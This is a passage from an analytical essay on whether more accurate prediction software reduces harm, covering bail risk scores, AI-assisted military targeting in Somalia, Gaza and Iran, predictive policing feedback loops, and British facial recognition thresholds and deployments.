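The bail results were more mixed. The scores made participants respond more sharply to differences in risk. The chance of jail fell by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant who seemed to have a 30 percent risk and rose by 8.7 points for one who seemed to have a 60 percent risk. Overall, participants jailed 42.1 percent of defendants instead of 44.5 percent. But Black defendants had higher estimated risks on average and benefited less. In the simulations, this change in how participants weighed risk added 1.9 percentage points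 to the gap between Black and white detention rates.

Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen scores expressed *less* support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

The participants were lay people making practice decisions for a few dollars, and judges or loan officers may behave differently. Green and Chen cite evidence that professionals share many of the same biases, so the worry is reasonable but not settled. The two researchers also don't know why the scores made people more cautious about loans but more discriminating about bail, so it would be hard to predict how a score would affect decisions in, say, a police control room.

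How an agency presents the score matters too. The economist Alex Albright studied a change in Kentucky in which judges kept receiving the same risk predictions but got different recommendations with them, and found that the recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. An article from the Minneapolis Fed about this research explains why decision-makers may lean towards being harsh. If a judge releases a defendant who then misses the trial, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have turned up. An official recommendation to release someone may make the judge more willing to do so, perhaps because it offers some protection from blame.

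### When fewer errors do mean less harm

Total harm falls with the error rate when something outside the system holds the other quantities steady. At the eye clinic, demand is fixed because the number of people with diabetes doesn't depend on how good the software is, so fewer mistakes per patient means fewer mistakes in total.

A cap on use can have the same effect. If a city's food inspectors can visit only 500 restaurants a year, and better predictions cut pointless visits from 200 to 100, extra inspections can't offset the improvement. But the cap has to apply to the action that does the harm. Many agencies have never needed a formal limit because they had only so much staff time. If software takes over the staff's work, an agency that wants to keep the old volume would need a written limit.

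Keeping the threshold fixed also helps, because it stops an organisation from acting on ever weaker evidence as its confidence in the system grows. But the number of people flagged can still change, as the middling score shows. To control that number, the organisation needs either a cap as well or a threshold that properly accounts for the people affected. If staff make the final decision, they have to keep applying the same standard after they start seeing the scores, which Green and Chen's participants did not do.

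Even when total harm falls, some people may be worse off than before. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that gives an expert a short list of answers to choose from. The list usually helps, but it sometimes leaves out the correct answer that the expert would have given alone. Using data from two studies with human participants, the paper finds a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm. It offers a way to keep the average harm below a limit that the user chooses. A hospital could then accept slightly more mistakes overall in exchange for fewer that its doctors would not have made alone.

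## Has AI-assisted targeting reduced harm to civilians?

Armies and their suppliers say AI helps spare civilians, but they have published very little that would let anyone check this claim. Palantir, the company behind the main US targeting platform, told reporters that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* notes that the Israeli army also argues its AI systems make attacks more precise.

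The claim is plausible, since guidance kits already let an air force use fewer and smaller bombs. Some mistakes that kill civilians also look like ones a computer could catch. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on thousands of incidents, describes a pilot who matched a threat report to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly troops. Software that compared the pilot's aim point with the reported location might have raised an alarm.

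Published accuracy figures give little support to the claim that AI-assisted targeting has reduced harm to civilians. In 2024, Bloomberg reported Pentagon data showing that the US military's Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for software, and the current version may do much better.

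US officials have mostly praised Maven for its speed. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that speed is "the benefit that you get from algorithms". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports a senior officer's statement that a 20-person targeting team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the formula for total harm, that kind of gain raises the number of decisions but does not by itself change the error rate.

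### From sensor to strike

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the two main parts of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. One is a set of computer vision algorithms that pick out objects such as vehicles in drone and satellite images. The other is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows information from drones, satellites, radar and written reports on one screen. Google worked on the programme at first but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over.

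A fixed target, such as a naval base, goes through a long process before a US strike. Analysts find it in satellite images and intelligence reports and add it to a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers review. In the last day or two before the attack, people check the target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. This account comes from former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Maven Smart System can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons, which cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. The military has mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, for which there may be no such list.

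Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional strike on a target of this kind. A phone enters an area the army is watching, and software translates a text sent from it as "launching soon". Another program matches the phone to a man and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, just enough to classify him as a fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The accuracy of any one of these programs isn't the accuracy of the strike. If four steps were each right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all four would be right only about 81 percent of the time.

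A program can also do its job correctly and still lead to a wrongful death. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) describes a vehicle that Maven detected, and human observers missed, in Syria in 2019 during the US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, a farm worker named Barakat. He said they were driving home from a day's work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his story is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the three men would have been safer if it hadn't.

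### Somalia before and after Maven

The most useful figures come from Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017, at an airbase that US special forces were using, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about the programme. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of US strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts of strikes and deaths, from which the deaths per strike follow:

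| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | over 1 in 5 | about 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike. To keep the total at 25 while carrying out 153 strikes, the US would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58 percent from the earlier rate.

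The average seems to have risen because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians, not because the harmful strikes became deadlier. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in the first period and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the second, and in both periods those strikes killed between two and three civilians each on average. With numbers this small, the rise in the share could easily be chance, but the increase from 64 strikes to 153 is far too large to be.

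All the death counts are minimums, and some deaths in remote areas probably never reached anyone who was counting.

### Why AI's part is hard to isolate

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Commanders could therefore act on weaker evidence that no civilians were present, which is a threshold effect. Looser rules alone would produce the pattern in the table, with more strikes and a larger share that harmed civilians.

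The rise also began too early for Maven to explain all of it. Amnesty International counted 14 US strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. Amnesty's totals differ from those of Airwars, but by Amnesty's count, strikes had more than doubled before the software could have had much effect. Maven may well have contributed later, because looser rules permit more strikes but someone still has to find the targets, and Maven is meant to find them faster.

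Better image analysis might also have prevented some of the mistakes in Somalia. The Intercept (2023) found that in one strike under the looser rules, a US task force mistook a woman and a child for an adult man. But the early Maven models were not especially promising. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes a detection accuracy "below 30 percent" for the first generation on new terrain, a figure that may not apply to Somalia.

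Researchers could separate Maven's effect from that of the rules by comparing strikes that used the software with similar strikes that didn't. But the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it, and may not know. In February 2024 the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Moore said that Maven had helped to find them. One attack killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson said there was no indication that it had, but added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

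Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the Somalia figures, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. Without Maven, the military might have carried out the same 153 strikes with worse information and killed more people.

More recent strikes will be even harder to study. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and by early December 2026 it had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia that year (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*).

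### Lavender and the number of permitted deaths

In Gaza, a rule about acceptable deaths may have mattered more than the accuracy of any software. Airwars reports that Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identifies people likely to belong to armed groups, had at one stage marked 37,000 potential targets. One Israeli intelligence source said of the human check, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

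The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, after interviewing six intelligence officers. They said the army checked a sample of Lavender's results by hand, found that about 90 percent were right and approved the system for wide use. A 10 percent error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. In earlier campaigns, they said, the army had not accepted any civilian deaths in attacks on junior militants.

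The army denied this account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is just a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said officers assess each target individually and don't attack when they expect excessive harm to civilians.

If the officers' account is right, eliminating Lavender's errors would have spared only some of the victims, because the error rate covers only whether the target was a militant and doesn't count bystanders. Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks, each of which kills the target and five bystanders. With an error rate of 10 percent, the attacks kill 500 bystanders and ten civilians whom the software wrongly marked as militants. Eliminating every error would save those ten, while choosing times and weapons so that each attack kills four bystanders instead of five would save 100.

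Someone has to decide how many bystander deaths are acceptable, and a commander could have used the same software with a limit of zero. A low limit might have ruled out most of the attacks on junior militants, especially those on their homes. That would have been a military disadvantage, which is a reason for officers to argue about the limit openly instead of treating it as a property of the technology. More careful human review wouldn't settle what the limit should be, though 20 seconds is plainly too short. An officer who spent an hour on each name could confirm that a man was a militant and then approve an attack that killed his neighbours.

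### The school in Minab

AI has been used most extensively in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The total reached 13,000 within a month. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

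The missiles that hit the elementary school in Minab on the first day seem to have struck their aim point, but the intelligence was out of date. Airwars has identified 123 children among the dead, none older than 13. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an analysis of satellite images showing that the school was walled off from the neighbouring naval base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The intelligence had therefore been wrong for about ten years. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but the note went unread and the military's systems didn't share information with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

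Officials have blamed different things at different times. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human error, because the target came from a list that analysts had built. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Newer satellite images showed the wall and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school.

Later findings are less favorable to the software. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who said that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* identifies the AI system as Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook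 India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. However, a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

The two explanations are compatible. Analysts may have put the school on the list years ago, and commanders may then have relied on software to prepare a thousand targets in a day without enough people to recheck them. The argument from accuracy also depends on safeguards staying the same, but the Pentagon had weakened them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth had "dramatically scaled back" an office that Congress created to prevent such strikes. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a database of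 records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

Supporters of military AI can fairly say that better software might have saved the children. benvanroo's *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* compares blaming AI for the Minab strike to blaming a self-driving car after a human driver runs a red light and hits it. But the comparison leaves out that the US chose to use its software to prepare strikes faster from an existing list, which also speeds up strikes on targets listed by mistake. Software that searched every target for signs of a school would have been a safeguard.

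Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said militaries lack features that would prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them. Lawfare similarly blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets and argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly. On this view, Minab is a reason to change what militaries buy and how they check it, not a reason to reject AI targeting itself.

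### Does precision make force easier to choose?

Some scholars worry that accurate weapons lead governments to use force more often. In *The Moral Hazard of Drones* (2012), the philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps argue that people take more risks when someone else bears the consequences, so a government that can kill its enemies without losing its own troops has less reason to ask whether it should. The political theorist Maja Zehfuss argues in *Targeting: Precision and the Production of Ethics* (2011) that praise for precision helps make bombing seem ethical, although it still kills civilians. In *Humanitized Violence* (2019), which discusses the US air war against the Islamic State, the sociologist Eric Bonds thinks that visible efforts to limit civilian deaths can help legitimise the killing that continues.

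These arguments are only partly about accuracy. A drone that usually missed would still keep its pilot out of danger, so Kaag and Kreps's worry applies to inaccurate drones too. AI also makes strikes easier by replacing staff, whether or not it chooses the right targets. To blame accuracy in particular, critics would need to show that leaders approved attacks they would have rejected if they had expected more mistakes. That is hard to show from outside, since leaders rarely say which attacks those were.

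The usual reply is that the alternative to a precise strike may be a heavier one. An army that will attack a town anyway will kill fewer people with guided bombs than with artillery. Both sides can be right, because they compare the same strikes with different alternatives. Suppose a government with precise weapons carries out 100 strikes that kill 20 civilians. If it would otherwise have carried out the same 100 strikes with cruder weapons and killed 50, precision has saved 30 lives. If it would have found cruder weapons acceptable for only 30 of the strikes, and those would have killed 15, precision has led to five more deaths.

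In Somalia, the alternative to an additional strike was probably no strike. The US was fighting a covert campaign of raids and drone attacks against insurgents, and nothing suggests that it would have shelled Somali towns if it hadn't had accurate drones. It is therefore quite plausible that accuracy made the US readier to use force, but because the rules also changed, it is impossible to say how much accuracy contributed to the additional strikes.

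Gaza is closer to the case described in the reply, because Israel would very likely have bombed heavily after the Hamas attack of October 2023 even without AI. But the reply also depends on the assumption that an army with precise weapons will use them to do less damage. Abraham, quoted by Arab Reform Initiative, thinks that AI instead let Israel achieve "the effective results of carpet bombing" while keeping the legitimacy of a targeted assault. If so, accuracy mainly changed how the bombing looked, and it neither caused the war nor made it much less destructive.

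The evidence from Iran is mixed. President Trump had political reasons for going to war, and it would be an exaggeration to say that Maven caused it. The software may have had more influence on how the US fought. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July the US commander in the region had reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. If US leaders expected a fast and precise campaign to win the war, confidence in the technology may have encouraged them to choose that campaign over a smaller one or none at all.

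## What has more accurate prediction and face matching changed in policing?

Police forces have published far more about their software than armies have, and researchers have tested some of that software in field trials with comparison groups. Older products predicted where crimes would happen or who would be involved. Newer ones mostly match faces, from a recorded image or live on the street. Better predictions have had little visible effect on crime. Face matching has improved greatly, and British police now use it on millions of people a year.

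### Arrests are not crimes

A crime enters police records only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it. People report most car thefts because their insurers want a police report. Hardly anyone reports their own drug use, so drug records mostly show where officers looked for drugs.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how this affects a forecast. They ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, then a leading commercial product, on the Oakland police department's records of drug crime. They also estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey, which suggested that people used drugs all over Oakland, at similar rates in each racial group. But the police records clustered in a few poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods, and the algorithm would have sent officers back there, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of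 white residents.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded drug crime by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm's forecasts for those places rose further above its forecasts for the rest of the city. An analyst checking the forecasts against the new records would have seen them come true, although drug use hadn't changed anywhere.

PredPol's makers reasonably answered that they didn't use the software for drug crime and relied instead on burglaries and car thefts that victims had reported. Some victims are less likely than others to call the police, but victims' reports depend much less than drug-crime records do on where officers had patrolled.

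*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models predictive policing mathematically, using an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, red for one neighbourhood and blue for another. Every morning the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If they find a crime, they add a ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other neighbourhood that day add no balls, because no officer was there to see them.

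Suppose both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. The police go to the red neighbourhood about 60 percent of the time, so they make about 60 percent of their discoveries there. Luck may move the share up or down, but it has no tendency to return to 50 percent. If the red neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its share moves towards 100 percent, though this can take a very long time. With 10 percent more crime in the red neighbourhood and 50 balls of each colour at the start, red's share is only about 61 percent by the time the urn holds 13,000 balls, compared with the 52 percent that would match its share of the crime.

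Ensign and colleagues also give a remedy. When the police find a crime, they draw a second ball and add the new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If a share *p* of the balls is red, red balls now build up at *p*(1 − *p*) times the red neighbourhood's crime rate and blue balls at *p*(1 − *p*) times the blue neighbourhood's, so the balls accumulate in proportion to the actual crime. The remedy gives less weight to discoveries in places the police visit often. A model that only fitted the old records more closely would keep the loop going.

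### What happened when police acted on predictions

Even a skewed forecast might help if officers prevented crimes by acting on it. Researchers tested this in several American cities:

| City | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Three police districts used monthly maps of predicted property crime, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime | No statistically significant difference in property crime |
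| Los Angeles | In three police divisions, chance decided each day whether officers got the software's map or a crime analyst's | 7.4 percent less crime at average patrol levels with the software's map, and no significant effect with the analyst's |
| Philadelphia | 20 districts, in four groups: officers told of the predictions, a marked car, an unmarked car, or no change | 31 percent less property crime in the predicted squares with a marked car (not statistically significant), and no clear benefit from the other two |
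| Chicago | 426 people on a police list compared with similar people who weren't | No change in their risk of being shot, but more arrests for shootings |

The Los Angeles trial is the most favourable to the software. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), by Mohler, Short and colleagues, reports that the software's maps captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts' maps in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Some of the researchers had helped found PredPol. Taken at face value, the result means that up to doubling the accuracy of the maps prevented about one crime in 14. A follow-up by members of the same team found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when police used the software's maps and days when they used the analysts'. This is somewhat reassuring, although the analysts worked from the same police records as the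 software.

Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) evaluated the Shreveport trial for the research organisation RAND and weren't sure whether the idea had failed or had only been carried out badly. The districts used the maps in different ways, and six districts were too few to detect a modest effect.

In Philadelphia, the police response seems to have mattered more than the forecast. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2021) gave the same kind of prediction to all three treated groups, but only marked car patrols made a noticeable difference. The predicted squares were 500 feet across and had so little crime that even a 31 percent fall could have been due to chance. That fall was probably also too small to affect citywide crime.

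Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, based mainly on their links through past arrests to homicide victims. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood's *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016) found that only three of the city's 405 homicide victims in the study period had been on the list. Officers got little guidance on how to help the people listed, and may have used the list to look for suspects after a shooting. The police later expanded the scheme to score almost 400,000 people.

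A newer Chicago model, published in 2022 in Rotaru, Huang and colleagues' *Event-level prediction of urban crime*, divided the city into squares about 1,000 feet across and predicted crimes a week ahead. News reports said it was 90 percent accurate. That figure was an AUC of about 0.9, which measures how well a model ranks risks, so it doesn't mean that nine warnings in ten were right. Suppose 2 percent of squares will have a crime of a given type that week. A model with this AUC might flag 70 percent of those squares and 10 percent of the rest, in which case seven out of eight warnings would be false.

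The 2022 study tested the model against past records and didn't test whether police could use it to prevent crime. The researchers were more interested in using it to study the police, and they warned against using it to direct patrols. They found signs that when crime rose, arrests increased in wealthier neighbourhoods but not in poorer ones.

The products in these trials are mostly no longer in use. Chicago dropped its list in 2019, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, shortly after The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. Police still map hot spots, and other companies sell software for planning patrols. Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of British forces had used some form of predictive policing.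 But much of the recent investment and argument in Britain has been about face matching.

### A stricter threshold, reversed

British detectives who have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, can search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, and then an investigating officer reviews the match and is supposed to look for other evidence. Police call this retrospective facial recognition.

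The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, updated the software in 2021. Tests the following year found a seven-fold increase in correct matches, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police searched the database more than half a million times between 2018 and 2024. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, they made 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024 alone. If the two counts cover the same kind of search, about half of the searches in those seven years took place in 2024.

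The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the updated software for the Home Office. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) first reports that the software returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches when their photograph was in the database. The laboratory also tested searches for people who were not in the database. At one setting, the software returned a false match in about 5.5 percent of these searches for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people. POST gives a rate of 9.9 percent for Black women.

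Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups, and then reversed the order the following month. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the same drop would reduce the number of searches with possible matches from about 14,000 to 3,500.

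Wilding and Boffey describe the stricter setting as a more accurate version of the system, but the algorithm was the same, so it would be safer to call it a different trade-off between false matches and missed ones. The fall from 56 to 14 percent doesn't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. If most did, the forces had a serious complaint, because some of those leads would have helped to solve rapes and burglaries. Otherwise, officers were mainly spared the work of ruling out innocent people.

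By the threshold rule, going back to the old setting makes sense only if a missed lead is much worse than a false match. Police may believe it is, since they expect an officer to catch a false match before it does any damage. But a missed lead affects the police directly, while a false match mostly harms the person wrongly matched, who was far more likely to be Black or Asian at the old setting. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition in London, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

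The Home Office wrote in its summary that the bias arose only "in a limited set of circumstances". The department and the police both stressed the human checks, saying that no one acts on a match alone and that forces had reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

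This defence has since weakened. POST links retrospective matching to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. In August, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the data protection regulator had found weaker compliance in retrospective matching than in live use. In November, a police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that officers relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases, and that some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

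Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the same inspectorate had earlier advised forces to "fully exploit" the technology and search the available databases before closing an investigation. The Home Office expected to have the replacement algorithm running in 2026, but said in November that forces could start introducing it in 2027. By then, police will have had a system with a known bias for more than two years, even though a stricter threshold was available from the start.

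### Live cameras in London

Live face recognition uses different software and has a much better record. Police mount cameras on a van or a lamp post, and when a passing face matches one on a watchlist, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

At the Cardiff football final in 2017, 93 percent of face-matching alerts were false. Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts, of which 10 (about 0.5 percent) were false. It scanned over 3 million faces, so it wrongly flagged roughly one passer-by in 300,000. The two forces used different cameras and watchlists, but no plausible adjustment for this would make the improvement small. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory also found a substantial improvement, with no difference in performance between population groups.

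Use grew at the same time. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts the Met's deployments by year. Zoë Garbett is a Green Party politician who wants the Met to stop using the technology, but the counts are simple enough:

| Year | Met deployments |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 23 |
| 2024 | 180 |
| 2025 | 231 |

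Deployments rose tenfold in two years. The available results for recent periods, some of which overlap, are:

| Place and period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| London, 2025 | over 3 million | 12 | 1,130 |
| Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London railway trial, reported September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
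| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | – | 117 |

Statewatch's *England* (2026) is the source of the Essex figures. It also reports 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026 but only 44 arrests from them, which is hard to reconcile with the Met's other figures.

False alerts show no sign of a harmful volume effect. The Met made about a dozen in a year, compared with more than 2,000 on one occasion in Cardiff. Even if it scanned ten times as many people, it could expect only about a hundred a year at the present rate. But it would have to monitor the size of its watchlists, because the software compares each passer-by with everyone on the list. Doubling the list roughly doubles the chance of a false alert if nothing else changes, and Garbett found that nearly every watchlist was larger than the previous one.

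The railway trial shows that a system with a low error rate can still be of little use. The trial produced one false match in half a million faces, which is an excellent result, but it did not lead directly to any arrests. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, puts its cost at £320,000.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a 10.5 percent fall in overall crime in Croydon compared with the previous year. The cameras may have contributed, and some of the people they found were wanted for rape or kidnap. But unlike the Los Angeles and Philadelphia trials, this comparison has no control, so it can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes, such as extra officers on the street.

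### Was accuracy the reason for the growth?

The Met went from 23 deployments of face recognition in 2023, the year of the favourable laboratory test, to 180 the next. This is consistent with the test having encouraged wider use, but ministers also promised wider use after the riots of summer 2024, and the government has since paid for vans. The Met was also short of money, and it argued in its annual report that the technology lets officers make more arrests with the same resources.

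In public, police and ministers mostly talk about arrests. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argued in June 2026 that policing would fail unless it could "keep pace with criminals through technology", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). They tend to bring up accuracy when answering critics. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, Rowley mentions that the technology is "highly accurate" alongside its 2,100 arrests and 12 false alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports both the Met's plan for "scaling up" and its announcement that no false alert had led to an arrest that year.

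The police already wanted to find more suspects, so greater accuracy probably did more to make face matching acceptable than to motivate its use. It removed the most embarrassing objection. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, which suggests that a force may well expand its use once such doubts are resolved. It is still impossible to say how many of the Met's 231 deployments in 2025 would have taken place with worse software.

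### Three million scans and a dozen false alerts

In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Garbett writes that they held him for 30 minutes.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the Met's 2024–25 figures were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but how surprising eight is depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If that share was 40 percent and the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more out of ten would happen about 1 percent of the time. If it was half, this would happen about 5 percent of the time. Unbiased software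 could still produce such a result, with the same harm to the people stopped, if the watchlist had a high share of Black faces, because Black passers-by would be more likely to resemble someone on it.

Police stopped a much larger group of people after alerts that were usually correct. In 2025, according to Garbett, officers stopped 925 people and took no further action, compared with 1,130 they arrested. Some people are on a watchlist because a court has put conditions on them, and police stop them to check that they are complying. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The other 79 stops don't count as errors. Many people would think such checks reasonable for this group, but the reason has to be that the checks protect someone, not that the match was correct.

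Some of the arrests raise the worry about flawless enforcement of minor rules. Theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest. Garbett also mentions a 36-year-old woman arrested for failing to appear in court over an assault in 2004, when she was probably 15.

The 3 million scans may also affect people who match nobody on the watchlist. The software deletes their biometric data at once, and they may never know they were scanned. But Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, thinks the cameras risk making London "feel like an open prison". People who expect to be watched may stay away from a protest or a meeting, however accurate the software is. In 2019 a London ethics panel found that younger people and Asian, Black and mixed-race people were much more likely to say they would avoid events with the cameras.

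There is no agreed way to measure the harm of a scan. But with 12 false alerts and more than 3 million scans in a year, the scans do more harm in total than the false alerts unless a false alert is at least 250,000 times as bad as a scan. If an instantly deleted scan does any harm, counting false alerts is not enough to assess the cameras.

The scans are also spread unevenly across London. Of the 231 deployments in 2025, 145 were in wards with a smaller white population than the London average. The Met chooses most locations because they are crime hotspots, using crime data, intelligence and operational experience. Police told Garbett that arrests made with the cameras don't count towards an area's crime rate. If so, that removes the most direct way for deployments to create a feedback loop of the kind Ensign and colleagues describe, although other patrols can still affect the crime data.

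Statewatch, which opposes most uses of face recognition, accepts that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing as the technology improves, but thinks the objections about privacy and democracy will remain. That seems right, and campaigners who objected mainly to false matches may find that the Met has answered their objection.

### What judges and ministers decided in 2026

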